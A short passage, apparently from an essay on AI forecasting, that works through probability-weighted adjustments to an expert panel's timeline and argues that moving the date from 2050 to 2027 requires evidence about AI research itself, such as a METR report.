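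A reader who sees a 25% chance that the panel's wait should be halved, and a 75% chance that it needs no change, would expect a wait of about 21 years instead of 24, which gives 2047. If the chance of halving is 50%, the wait is 18 years and the date is 2044. The record since 2022 is a good reason to move a panel's date earlier by several years, but not from 2050 to 2027. Justifying 2027 requires evidence about AI research itself, such as METR's report, which appeared after the panel had answered.
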